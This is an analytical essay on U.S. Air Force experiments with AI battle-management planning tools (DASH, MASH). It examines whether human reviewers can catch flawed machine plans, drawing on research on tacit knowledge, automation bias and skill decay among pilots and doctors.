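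The scenarios included Army missile defense batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities, which many of the crews did not know well. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said he automatically thought of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft, when he needed to investigate something, although a space system might do the job without endangering the aircraft. He welcomed software that suggested such options, but said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The software therefore helped him most with the systems on which he was least able to check its suggestions.

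### Ninety-seven percent against 48

In DASH 3, the software had to build whole courses of action. It started from a target and a weapon already matched to it, worked out what support the attack would need, and laid out the steps, including where everyone would end up afterwards. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, the problems included planning an airstrike, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

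According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software generated courses of action in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Of the courses of action from the best tools, 97 percent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of those people produced.

The comparison sets the best software against typical people. Breaking Defense attributes the 97 percent to one company's tool, and the Air Force has not released scores for the others. Choosing the top scorer after the test also tends to overstate its ability. Suppose, for illustration, that seven tools were equally good and each produced valid plans 85 percent of the time. If judges graded 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93 percent. Such luck cannot explain the whole gap between 97 and 48, but a buyer should expect the winning tool to do somewhat worse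 next time. The fairest comparisons would match the best tool with the best crew and the average tool with the average crew.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organizers had also deliberately taken the people outside their normal training, given them one hour to solve problems spanning several domains, and put them under stress. Most had experience mainly in air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including tables of missiles and jammers, and many forgot or misremembered the details when they needed them.

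The 48 percent is better read as a measure of how crews cope with new problems and too much information, because the Air Force would have found out long ago if half of all plans in ordinary air operations were unworkable. A war against China would probably bring plenty of new problems and excess information, so the test may be fair for the conditions that worry the Air Force most. But it is a poor guide to whether software can beat experienced battle managers at familiar work.

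Richards and Arrington pointed out that the time of under a minute also doesn't include the winning company's earlier work on the data and written guidance. In a war, both would keep changing, and someone would have to repeat that work or automate it.

Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither its report nor Henley's release identifies the judges or defines "viable" and "tactically valid." The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) lists speed, correctness, completeness and user experience as measures, but the list doesn't specify who decides whether a plan is correct.

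How the plans were graded could change what the scores mean. If experienced officers graded them, the 97 percent is their professional opinion, and it would be stronger evidence if they did not know which plans came from software. If the judges checked plans against the Transformational Model, the companies had an advantage. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, that the Air Force held several sessions to teach the companies the model and the outputs it expected. Under that kind of grading, a crew could have produced a workable plan and still lost marks for leaving out a step that seemed too obvious to write down.

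Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3. The developers had designed the tools to avoid them, and basing the software's answers on a fixed set of checked data is a well-established way to do that. But the organizers had to simulate the weather by hand, by announcing an airfield closure or a delay, so the result does not show that developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described, in which a tool matched a weapon to a target without accounting for clouds.

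The published figures also compare machines with people, although the Air Force intends to use both together. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point. It would be useful to know how often crews found the flaws in such plans, and how often they made a good one worse. Even a tool that is right 97 percent of the time needs checking. If its errors were independent, a crew that approved 30 of its plans without reading them would have about a 60 percent chance of approving at least one bad one.

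DASH 3 is good evidence that software given clean data can write acceptable plans far faster than crews under pressure. Ohlund said afterwards that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. But they were quick prototypes from 2025, and any that relied on language models could now use much better ones.

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three decisions in an experiment called MASH. One company's software proposed what to do about a target, a second company's matched units to that proposal, and a third company's built the course of action. A program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

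In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier. With the software, it completed five or six in the same time. Sochia called the software's options accurate, but the release gives no accuracy figure, and Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysts were still working on the data. As in DASH 1, the team had also had a week of practice before the faster run.

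Accuracy matters more in a chain like this because each tool uses the output of the one before it. If three tools were each right 90 percent of the time and none corrected an earlier error, only about 73 percent of the final plans would be sound. A battle manager who sees only the finished plan may also struggle to tell which tool introduced an error.

In MASH, the operators also served as expert evaluators of the software. They tested its reasoning, looked for its limits and told the programmers sitting behind them what to change, so the software's performance depended partly on the battle managers' corrections. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the laboratory, said the number and quality of the plans rose remarkably in the second week.

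The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) announced another round for July 13 to 23. The software would have to find gaps in how forces were positioned and supplied, weigh trade-offs and assess countermoves. The laboratory offered each company up to about $36,000, enough for a prototype but far less than a finished military system costs.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* probably describes the same event, which it calls the latest DASH. A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. The release gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Ohlund said the program was moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, in which people must weigh trade-offs and act before the enemy does.

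Such problems are closer to war but harder to score. Judges can agree that an infrared weapon will not work through cloud but may disagree about whether to risk a tanker to save a strike. When they disagree, the percentage of plans rated "valid" depends heavily on whom the Air Force asks.

### Posts that disappear with the aircraft

Battle managers had reasons to worry about their careers before any of these experiments. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Does the Future Look Like for Battle Managers?*, an article on a symposium in early 2024, the field has more than 2,400 enlisted airmen and 1,800 officers. Many of their posts are tied to particular aircraft, so when the Air Force retires an aircraft, it can lose the posts too, even if it needs the skill as much as before.

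By then the service had retired all its E-8C JSTARS aircraft, which tracked vehicles on the ground. It was also reducing its fleet of E-3 Sentries, the radar aircraft from which many battle managers work. It planned to replace both with satellites and a newer radar aircraft, the E-7 Wedgetail, but did not expect the first E-7 until 2027. Officials described negotiations with Boeing, the manufacturer, as hard, which suggested that the aircraft could arrive even later.

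Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an air power research organization, warned that the gap could leave important groups of battle managers "with no option except to get out." Colonel Joshua Koslov, who commanded an electronic warfare wing, had seen the same problem among electronic warfare officers. The Air Force trains them for particular aircraft, so retiring those aircraft reduces the supply of officers.

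The Air Force could move battle managers to ground stations or create posts that do not depend on an aircraft. In 2024, the generals in charge of modernization said they wanted to create such posts, but it was still unclear how they would manage the change. When a battle manager leaves after ten years, the service needs another ten to develop someone with the same experience, even if a new aircraft arrives in 2027.

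If the number of battle managers has fallen since 2024, that is weak evidence that AI has displaced any of them. A shortage and displacement by AI could still reinforce each other, because a service short of battle managers has a stronger reason to buy software and fewer experienced people to test it.

### More demand, and perhaps less skill

Air Force leaders generally expect battle managers to become more important. Brigadier General Daniel Clayton, who directed the program before Cannon and Ohlund, predicted in 2024 that the service would need more people who could make battle management decisions, though "not necessarily" more air battle managers. He thought the need would come from the Air Force's plan to scatter its units across many small bases and move them often. Brown likewise writes that the role "only becomes more critical" as the service modernizes, but this appears in a public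 affairs article, which would be unlikely to predict decline.

Other officials' aims suggest a need for fewer people. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the 2025 experiments, told DefenseScoop, "Eventually, we'd like to teach a computer to do what a human can do." Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, would go further. *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he said in July 2026 that AI should decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person. He was talking about human operators in general. The DASH organizers, by contrast, say that a person will always make the final decision.

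The number of battle managers the Air Force needs depends mainly on how many decisions it expects them to make. Suppose Sochia's experience is typical and one crew with software can do the work of five. The Air Force could then handle the current number of taskings with a fifth of its crews, but it would need all of them if a war with China produced five times as many taskings. Time spent checking the software's output would raise the number of crews needed, while software that issued its own orders would lower it. The Air Force has not published such an estimate, so the confident predictions on both sides have little support.

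There could also be fewer battle managers, each responsible for more of the fight. Each person's skill would then matter more, and the present plans put that skill at risk. The Air Force can count its battle manager posts every year, but it would probably notice a loss of judgment only when crews began to approve bad plans.

Ohlund distinguishes a software user "in the loop," who helps work out the decision, from one "on the loop," who only makes the final choice after the computer has sorted and prioritized its recommendations. SIGNAL Media calls the second arrangement a more sophisticated role for the machine.

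Moving people onto the loop would save the most time. But Major Elliott, quoted earlier, thinks battle managers learn to set priorities through repetition, and they would lose that practice if software prioritized the tasks. Zall hopes that battle managers will use the time they save for moral decisions and creative solutions. Some would, but a creative solution in this job is often an unusual combination of aircraft, weapons and timing, and people learn which combinations work partly by putting them together.

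The new work of testing and correcting software would keep some people in practice. The scenario designers for the latest DASH have more than 50 years of combined operational experience, and the companies depended on crews who could tell them when a plan was wrong. The Air Force would also need people with that knowledge to win over other airmen, since its plans depend on airmen trusting AI agents (Tucker, 2026, *Will airmen trust AI?*). But a few dozen experts can test software for the whole service, so this work would not give thousands of other battle managers the daily practice that the experts gained their skill from.

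## Whether judging a machine's plan requires experience of making plans

A commander who approves a machine's plans has to be able to stop a bad one. The main worry about automated planning is that future commanders will lose this ability, even if the software is usually right. Set out as an argument, the worry has four steps:

1. Someone must be able to spot a bad machine plan before a force carries it out.
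2. Spotting one takes tacit tactical knowledge.
3. Officers gain that knowledge mainly by making plans and seeing them tested.
4. Machine tasking removes most of that practice.

If all four are true, the ability to judge plans will fade as the officers who made their own plans retire. Early trials of the software would not reveal the problem, because the reviewers would still have experience of making plans.

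The claim that officers learn through practice has support inside the Army. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) write that decision games, map exercises and rehearsals produce tacit knowledge, but they offer no measurements. How much practice the machines would remove, and what could replace it, are questions about training. All of this matters little if a reviewer can judge a machine's plan without tacit knowledge, or if nobody needs to review the plans.

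### A plan that scores well and fails

Suppose a brigade has to destroy some missile launchers on the far side of a river before they can fire on a convoy. The machine control system offers two plans, scored 92 and 81 out of 100. In the 92-point plan, two columns of twelve vehicles each cross at the same ford, one after the other, and then attack from two sides at once. The system allows one minute per vehicle, or 24 minutes for the whole crossing. Its map data correctly list the ford as passable.

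An officer who has taken vehicles through a ford would suspect that the first column will churn the far bank into mud. If each vehicle in the second column then needs three minutes to cross, that column takes 36 minutes instead of 12 and arrives 24 minutes late, so the first column attacks alone and the launchers escape. The 81-point plan, which uses one column and a longer bombardment, would have worked.

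Every fact in the 92-point plan was true when the system used it. The officer may not have a rule about vehicles and river banks either, and may be relying only on the memory of an afternoon spent towing trucks.

Such an officer's value as a reviewer depends on how often the plans are bad. The best tool in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment produced valid plans 97 percent of the time. If a reviewer catches half of that tool's bad plans and wrongly rejects 5 percent of its good ones, then out of 100 plans the reviewer stops one or two bad ones and sends back about five good ones. That is worthwhile in war, where a bad plan can get people killed and a rerun takes minutes. A reviewer who wrongly rejects good plans at the same rate but catches only one bad plan in ten would send back about 16 good plans for each bad one stopped, and commanders in a hurry might reasonably skip the review. As the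 software improves, reviewers therefore have to judge plans more accurately to justify the delay, while they see fewer bad plans to learn from.

### How experienced people judge a plan

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of tacit knowledge. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with things "that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps a bicycle upright without being able to explain how, and may even believe a wrong explanation. Polanyi thinks much expert judgment works the same way. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they have to practice at the bedside, under a teacher, before they can recognize it in a patient.

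According to Polanyi, an expert relies on many small details while attending to the whole they form, and so cannot list them afterwards. An officer could likewise read the doctrine on river crossings and still fail to anticipate the mud.

The U.S. Army paid for a field study of how people use this kind of knowledge under pressure. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described a difficult and unusual fire, usually from the past year. The interviewers reconstructed each incident on a timeline and found 156 moments in all when the officer could have done something else.

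In fewer than 12 percent of these cases, there was some sign that the officer had compared two or more options. In over 80 percent, the officer recognized the situation as typical and knew the usual response. Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these findings. In this model, an expert sees a familiar pattern, which brings a plausible action to mind, and then imagines carrying it out in the present situation. If the expert foresees a problem, they amend the action or, if that is impossible, move on to the next most plausible one.

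A reviewer of a machine's plan also has to imagine it being carried out. An officer who pictures the river crossing and sees trucks stuck on the bank is drawing on the same experience needed to plan it. The model therefore supports the claim that judging a plan takes tacit knowledge. But reviewing a machine's plan may be harder than what the firefighters did, because they were testing their own first idea, which was nearly always a familiar one. A machine's plan may resemble nothing the reviewer has seen, so the reviewer has to rely less on recognition and more on imagination.

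The study is limited as evidence here because it relies on interviews, which depend on memory and on how well people understand their own thinking. Klein and colleagues call their identification of decision points largely inferential, because the officers rarely saw themselves as choosing between alternatives. To avoid finding only what they hoped to find, the interviewers looked first for rules and deliberate comparison, and considered other accounts only when they found neither. All 26 firefighters were also experienced, so the results do not show how much worse a novice would do. Firefighters have only seconds or minutes to decide, so the model fits a battle manager better than a planning staff, which has hours to reason through a plan step by step.

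### Whether commanders have the right experience

Long experience does not always produce good judgment. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when it does. Klein had led the firefighter study and admired experts, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment.

Kahneman and Klein agreed that people can develop skilled intuition only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and they have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Feeling confident is poor evidence that either condition holds. Kahneman and Klein count warfare, along with poker, as uncertain but still regular enough to learn, because the best moves reliably improve the odds of success without guaranteeing it. They mention warfare only as an example and give no evidence that it meets this description.

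The practice condition is harder for commanders to meet. An American officer can serve for 25 years without seeing a large war against an equally strong enemy, and a general who plans one will probably be doing it for the first time. Some of what a general has to predict may not be learnable. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's 15-year study of political and economic forecasts, in which highly educated experts made long-term forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

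A commander can still be an expert in parts of the job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal in most professions. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Exercises give officers quick feedback on how long a column takes to move, how much fuel an aircraft burns, or whether two units can meet on time in the dark. They give almost none on how an enemy government will respond to losing its missiles. So the case for tacit knowledge is strongest for tactical detail, the part of planning a machine would take over.

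Exercises can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by examining their tongues, without washing between patients, and so gave them the disease. If river banks never turned to mud in a training simulation, both officers and software trained on it would learn that two columns can share a ford.

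None of this gives the machine a clear advantage. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 comparisons between simple algorithms and human judges, mostly in psychology and medicine. The algorithms did better in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in 8. They did better largely because they apply weak cues more consistently than people do. But building a good algorithm requires a reliable measure of success, many similar cases, and conditions that will not soon change. Large wars provide little of this, and they are too rare to give commanders enough practice or software enough data.

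### What players did in the CSBA wargames

Clark and colleagues used three wargames set in about 2035 to test whether people would trust a machine's plans. American forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo while supporting its government, then confronted a regional power that was attacking US allies, and finally attacked a network of radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya.

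Two American teams played each game with forces of roughly equal overall strength. The Traditional team had a projection of the force that the Pentagon plans to buy, and it worked out its own force packages and tactics. The Mosaic team had a command cell, which set the strategy, and three planning cells. Each planning cell controlled a third of the small units and used a simplified stand-in for the machine control system. The enemy followed a script, which the referees could adjust, and a computer model calculated the results of each turn.

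The players in the planning cells quickly accepted the system and most of its plans. They regarded its proposals as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time fine-tuning them. Clark and colleagues present this as evidence that commanders can come to trust such a system. But they also write that players tended to accept its force packages and tactics "without significant question or analysis."

Each plan came with a figure of merit, a single number that combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well the plan fitted the commander's orders. Clark and colleagues say this number was not a true measure of what the force could do, but the teams focused on it when choosing among the three options. Teams that chose this way would have taken the 92-point plan and sent both columns through the ford.

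The rule against writing a plan by hand also gave the players one less reason to examine the machine's plan closely, even if they could have written their own. People who have to produce an alternative usually look harder for faults in the original, and nobody in the games had to produce one.

The players did often question plans with unusual combinations of forces and ask why a particular unit was needed. Clark and colleagues do not explain how this fits with their remark that players accepted plans without much question. Perhaps the players challenged only the plans that looked strange. If so, they would miss many bad plans, because a bad plan, such as one that puts a column of trucks at a ford, can look ordinary.

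Clark and colleagues partly blame the lack of analysis on the proxy, which had none of the modeling that a real system would have and described each unit in extremely simple terms. This left the players little to analyze, and they couldn't have noticed a problem such as mud because the game didn't include it. Clark and colleagues also point out that the Mosaic side had more people, which may have helped it consider more tasks, and that a live opponent would have tested the concept better.

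The games also don't show whether the players were wrong to accept so many of the machine's proposals. Clark and colleagues report no trial with a deliberately bad plan, and many of the proposals may have been good by the standards of the game. In the third game, the Mosaic team reached its objectives and the Traditional team did not. The games are decent evidence that people will quickly come to rely on a machine's plans, but they provide almost no evidence about whether people can tell good plans from bad ones.

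### Pilots who accepted a bad route

Even experts can show automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interface design contributes to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

An older experiment with airline pilots comes closer than the wargames to testing whether experts can catch a bad plan, because the researchers deliberately included one. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to change an aircraft's route in four situations.

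The researchers randomly gave each pilot one of three versions of a planning program. In the simplest, the pilot drew routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. The next version could also find a route within limits that the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The most automated version suggested a new route as soon as it detected a problem. In one of the four situations, the computer's route was poor because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. Airline pilots know that forecasts can be wrong, and the researchers wanted to see whether an automatic suggestion would stop pilots from using that knowledge.

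Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, another report on the experiment, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The exact ratio is unreliable because only ten pilots used each version. But the pilots were all experienced and were randomly assigned to the versions, so a difference that large probably came from the design.

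Layton and colleagues also found no apparent relationship between a pilot's performance and the amount or type of flying experience. This is evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that experienced people catch bad plans which inexperienced people miss. But all the participants had some flying experience, so the result does not show that experience is useless. Most likely, a reviewer needs both relevant knowledge and some prompt to use it.

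The pilots' comments suggest that this prompt might be having an idea of their own to compare with what the screen shows. One pilot, drawing a route around a storm, thought the storm might drift farther south than forecast and moved the route to allow for that. Another looked at the radar and decided to go north before asking the computer, then checked that the computer's route was about the same. Two pilots prove little, but a team at the Army War College that instead asked its AI tool for a solution first took half an hour to notice the flaw.

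Commanders could sketch a plan before they look at the machine's. This would use up some of the time that automation is meant to save, but it would keep them in practice at planning.

### Other ways to catch a bad plan

People can often recognize a good answer that they could not have found. Kahneman and Klein note that chess players such as Bobby Fischer saw patterns that other grandmasters missed, although weaker players could see that an idea was sound when someone led them through it. Few people can quickly name a word that goes with "dive," "light" and "rocket," but most people accept "sky" when they hear it. If plans are like this, a reviewer needs less skill than the best planner, and a few years of planning might be enough preparation for reviewing plans, which once took a career.

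But the weaker players did play chess, and somebody led them through the idea, while a reviewer has to find the mud without help. People also skip checks that are easy. Kahneman and Klein cite a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though adding the two prices would then give $1.20. About half of the students at top American universities got it wrong, as did about 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones.

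The wargame players wanted a diagram of the planned movements and communications, and an explanation of what each unit contributed. Both would help a reviewer who knows what to look for. A diagram would show 24 vehicles going through one ford, but it would not show the bank giving way. Clark and colleagues expect such explanations to make commanders less inclined to break up the machine's force packages, which would be a benefit only if the packages were good. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept every plan makes them worse reviewers, so a fair trial would have to measure whether explanations help people reject bad plans.

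Simulation is probably the best answer to the claim that every reviewer needs tacit knowledge. Software could run a plan thousands of times with different assumptions and report which changes make it fail. If one run tripled the crossing time at the ford, the system would flag the danger even if nobody in the headquarters had ever towed a truck.

Someone still has to decide what the simulation should vary, and a program that treats crossing times as fixed will never find the problem. But a small group of experts could make those decisions for a whole service. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect infections before blood tests did, but could not at first explain how. Researchers questioned the nurses about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not in the medical literature. A follow-up study confirmed the findings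 with nurses at a second hospital and led to a training program based on them. Much tacit knowledge may similarly be knowledge that nobody has written down yet. A service would have to collect this knowledge while it still had experienced planners to question.

People trust many machines they cannot check, because those machines have worked before. If a planning system had a long enough record of success, people might not need to inspect each plan, and the first step of the argument would fail. As a rough statistical guide, a system that has produced 300 plans without a serious failure very probably has a failure rate below 1 percent. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 plans without a serious failure.

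Simulations could supply that many plans, but wars could not. The calculation also holds only if future cases resemble the tested ones, and an enemy will try to make them different. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), an article on military decision-making, argues that machine predictions get worse where data are sparse or manipulated by an enemy, and that commanders' own judgment will therefore matter more. The article underrates what current systems can do with unfamiliar problems. Its point about deception still holds, because an enemy has reason to study a system with an excellent record.

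Kahneman and Klein think people must keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgment, in case its performance slips or the environment changes. They add that this supervision is hard to maintain because people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

Nobody leads the reviewer to the flaw in a machine's plan, but a second program could help by criticizing the plans that the first produces. It could, for example, have prompted the reviewer to consider what happens if the crossing takes an hour. Human teams already have a similar method, Klein's premortem, in which members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why.

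A critic program is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the planning program. Suppose that 5 percent of plans have a serious flaw and the critic catches 80 percent of them. Only 1 percent of all plans then get through with a serious flaw. But suppose half of the flawed plans come from faulty data that both programs share, such as a map that wrongly shows a usable ford. If the critic catches none of those and still catches 80 percent of the rest, 3 percent of all plans get through with a serious flaw.

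*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes how the staff of U.S. Forces Japan, where Denzel is a planner, had language models produce several different accounts of the command's roles and missions. Each was coherent but failed at a different point, usually because it favored one role at the expense of another. The planners concluded that no single account would work and advised the commander to accept three separate roles. The models made the comparison easier, but according to Denzel, the planners worked out where each version failed.

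Denzel worries most about plans that are tidy, balanced and complete but avoid choosing which aim should come first. He has seen staffs treat such plans as a substitute for a decision. No simulation would reveal this flaw, because the plan is workable. Spotting it requires a clear understanding of what the commander wants, which an officer might gain without drafting tactics.

### Keeping the uses narrow

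Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programs, prefers to limit what the software does, at least initially. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he says that with narrow uses "we can still have a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like, so operators can second-guess the system. He says the "sweet point" depends on how complex the problem is, how well a person can connect the inputs to the outputs, and how much people trust the model.

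This is a sensible way to start, because a battle manager who asks for an aircraft to attack one truck has a rough idea of the answer before the software responds and will notice if it proposes a tanker. Forming an expectation first also helped the pilots.

Intuition becomes less useful for judging plans as the tools are put to wider uses. A plan for dozens of units has too many parts for anyone to have a clear expectation of the whole. Linking narrow tools together, as in the MASH experiment, creates the same difficulty, because an operator might have sound intuition about each tool but none about the final plan.

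Mosaic warfare would go further still, since it relies on unfamiliar plans to surprise the enemy. Clark and colleagues accept that some of these plans may be less likely to succeed on paper than traditional tactics. A plan that surprises the enemy this way will often surprise the commander too, so commanders would give up Cropsey's safety net to gain the concept's main advantage. They would have to rely mostly on simulation, critics and the system's record.

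Even narrow uses of the machine protect a service only while its operators have intuitions they formed without it. Battle managers who have spent years matching aircraft to targets know roughly which matches work. A newcomer who has only watched the software do it will learn what its answers usually look like and will quickly notice an unusual one, but a mistake the software has always made will look normal to them.

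## Loss of skill when a machine does the work

A battle manager who matched aircraft to targets for ten years before the software arrived may slowly lose the skill, while a newcomer who has only used the software may never develop it. Either would struggle if the software failed or proposed a bad plan. Some practice might restore the veteran's skill, but the newcomer would have to learn the job from the beginning.

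### Telling a loss from a harmless change

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through disuse. Newcomers who have always had a machine do the work never acquire the skill in the first place. Some skills, though, are no longer needed once a machine takes over. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely, so the Navy would lose nothing it wants if a pilot forgot how to fly a launch by hand.

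To tell these cases apart, a service has to measure how well people perform without the machine before and after they start using it. It then has to decide whether it still needs them to have that skill.

Suppose a planner looks for serious flaws in ten plans. If the planner finds eight before working with the machine for a year and only five afterward, the planner's skill has decayed. Newcomers have no earlier score, so those who learned with the machine have to be compared with those who learned to plan by hand. If, after a year in the job, the hand-trained newcomers find seven flaws and the machine-trained newcomers find four, the machine-trained group has failed to learn part of the skill. Being slow at formatting orders by hand matters only to a headquarters that expects to lose its computers.

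Deciding what a service still needs is harder than it looks, since judging a machine's plan may take the skill of writing one.

Ordinary performance records do not settle whether people are losing skill, because they show how well people work with their tools. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data workplaces in general collect on AI reveal much more about how people use skills they already have than about whether the next generation is gaining them. The Air Force's first DASH experiment had the same gap, since nobody reported retesting the crews without the software afterwards, though two weeks would probably have been too short to find a loss.

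### The hardest cases with the least practice

The classic argument about skill and automation comes from industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considers an operator whose process now runs automatically. The operator has to monitor the system and, if it fails, either call someone more experienced or take over.

An operator who takes over from the machine needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. People keep both skills by running the process, which the machine now does for them. Because the machine handles ordinary conditions, operators take over only when something is wrong, so they face the hardest cases with the least recent practice.

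Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshot in both directions. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may start to perform like a beginner. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from watching to controlling.

The argument that automation erodes skill applies most directly to battle managers. Software could handle routine taskings, such as sending the nearest aircraft with a suitable bomb, and the battle manager would take over when the situation became difficult, for example when the enemy had jammed the links and a tanker had turned for home. But the manager would have missed that morning's routine taskings, which show how long a diversion really takes. A staff planning three days ahead has more time to rerun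 the software, adapt an old plan or call someone who knows what to do.

Bainbridge's reasoning does not depend on any particular technology, but it cannot show how fast a skill fades or which skills fade first. It also assumes that operators once did the work by hand. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, points out that many of today's systems were automated from the beginning, so their operators never had a manual skill to lose.

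### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours, switched off different parts of the automation, and graded the pilots' performance. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in aircraft with a navigation computer.

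The pilots could still mostly hold their course, speed and altitude when flying by hand, though only two of them ever practiced with both the autopilot and its guidance display turned off. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next.

| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who made a significant error |
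|---|---|
| Tuning a navigation beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Keeping clear of a stall with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

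Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted in the navigation exercise. When instruments were faulty, nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but about a third of them did not check the working altimeter or heading indicator elsewhere in the cockpit. A reviewer of machine-made plans could similarly sense that a plan looks odd and not find out why.

The study's main limitation is that nobody had tested these pilots before they flew automated aircraft, so some may always have made such errors. The researchers had also told the copilot not to point out mistakes, though a real copilot would. An outside expert told Inside Science that 16 pilots was a reasonable number for such an expensive experiment, but it is too few to give exact percentages.

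In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, tested them, and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills lasted well, but their ability to remember procedures, calculate in their heads and recognize abnormal situations declined significantly. These pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot can follow along while the computer navigates.

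Whether pilots follow the flight while the computer navigates may matter a great deal. Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20 percent of the time when the computer navigated and 5 percent when it did not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Perhaps paying attention helps pilots keep their skills, or perhaps the minds of weaker pilots wander more.

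Planning uses the kind of skill that faded. Volz (2018) tested the loss of this skill more directly in *Cognitive skill degradation*, though with beginners. Fifty-nine students learned to calculate headings, flight times and fuel with a manual flight computer, and 46 of them completed all five sessions over nine weeks. One group always worked by hand, another used a tablet version for the middle three sessions before returning to the manual one, and a third alternated between the two. The tablet group lost the most skill, the alternating group lost less, and the group that always worked by hand lost the least.

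Volz concludes that using the automated tool does not keep the manual skill alive. That seems right, but the experiment had no group that went without practice altogether, so it cannot show whether using the tablet was any better than doing nothing. The students had also had only one lesson, so they had little to forget. And fuel arithmetic is the part of planning that a service can most safely leave to a machine, provided that somebody still notices an absurd answer. The pilots Volz interviewed thought the ability to notice such errors was at risk too. They estimate a figure themselves before they trust the computer's, and they said novices often do not.

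### Whether experts decline within months

The fastest loss of skill in the recent research took about three months. It occurred among endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics used the tool on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who averaged almost 28 years' experience, found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large.

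This is the right comparison because it covers the same doctors working without the machine, before and after the clinics adopted it, on a task they still had to do. But Poland also suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with the machine. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, so they may have hurried rather than lost skill.

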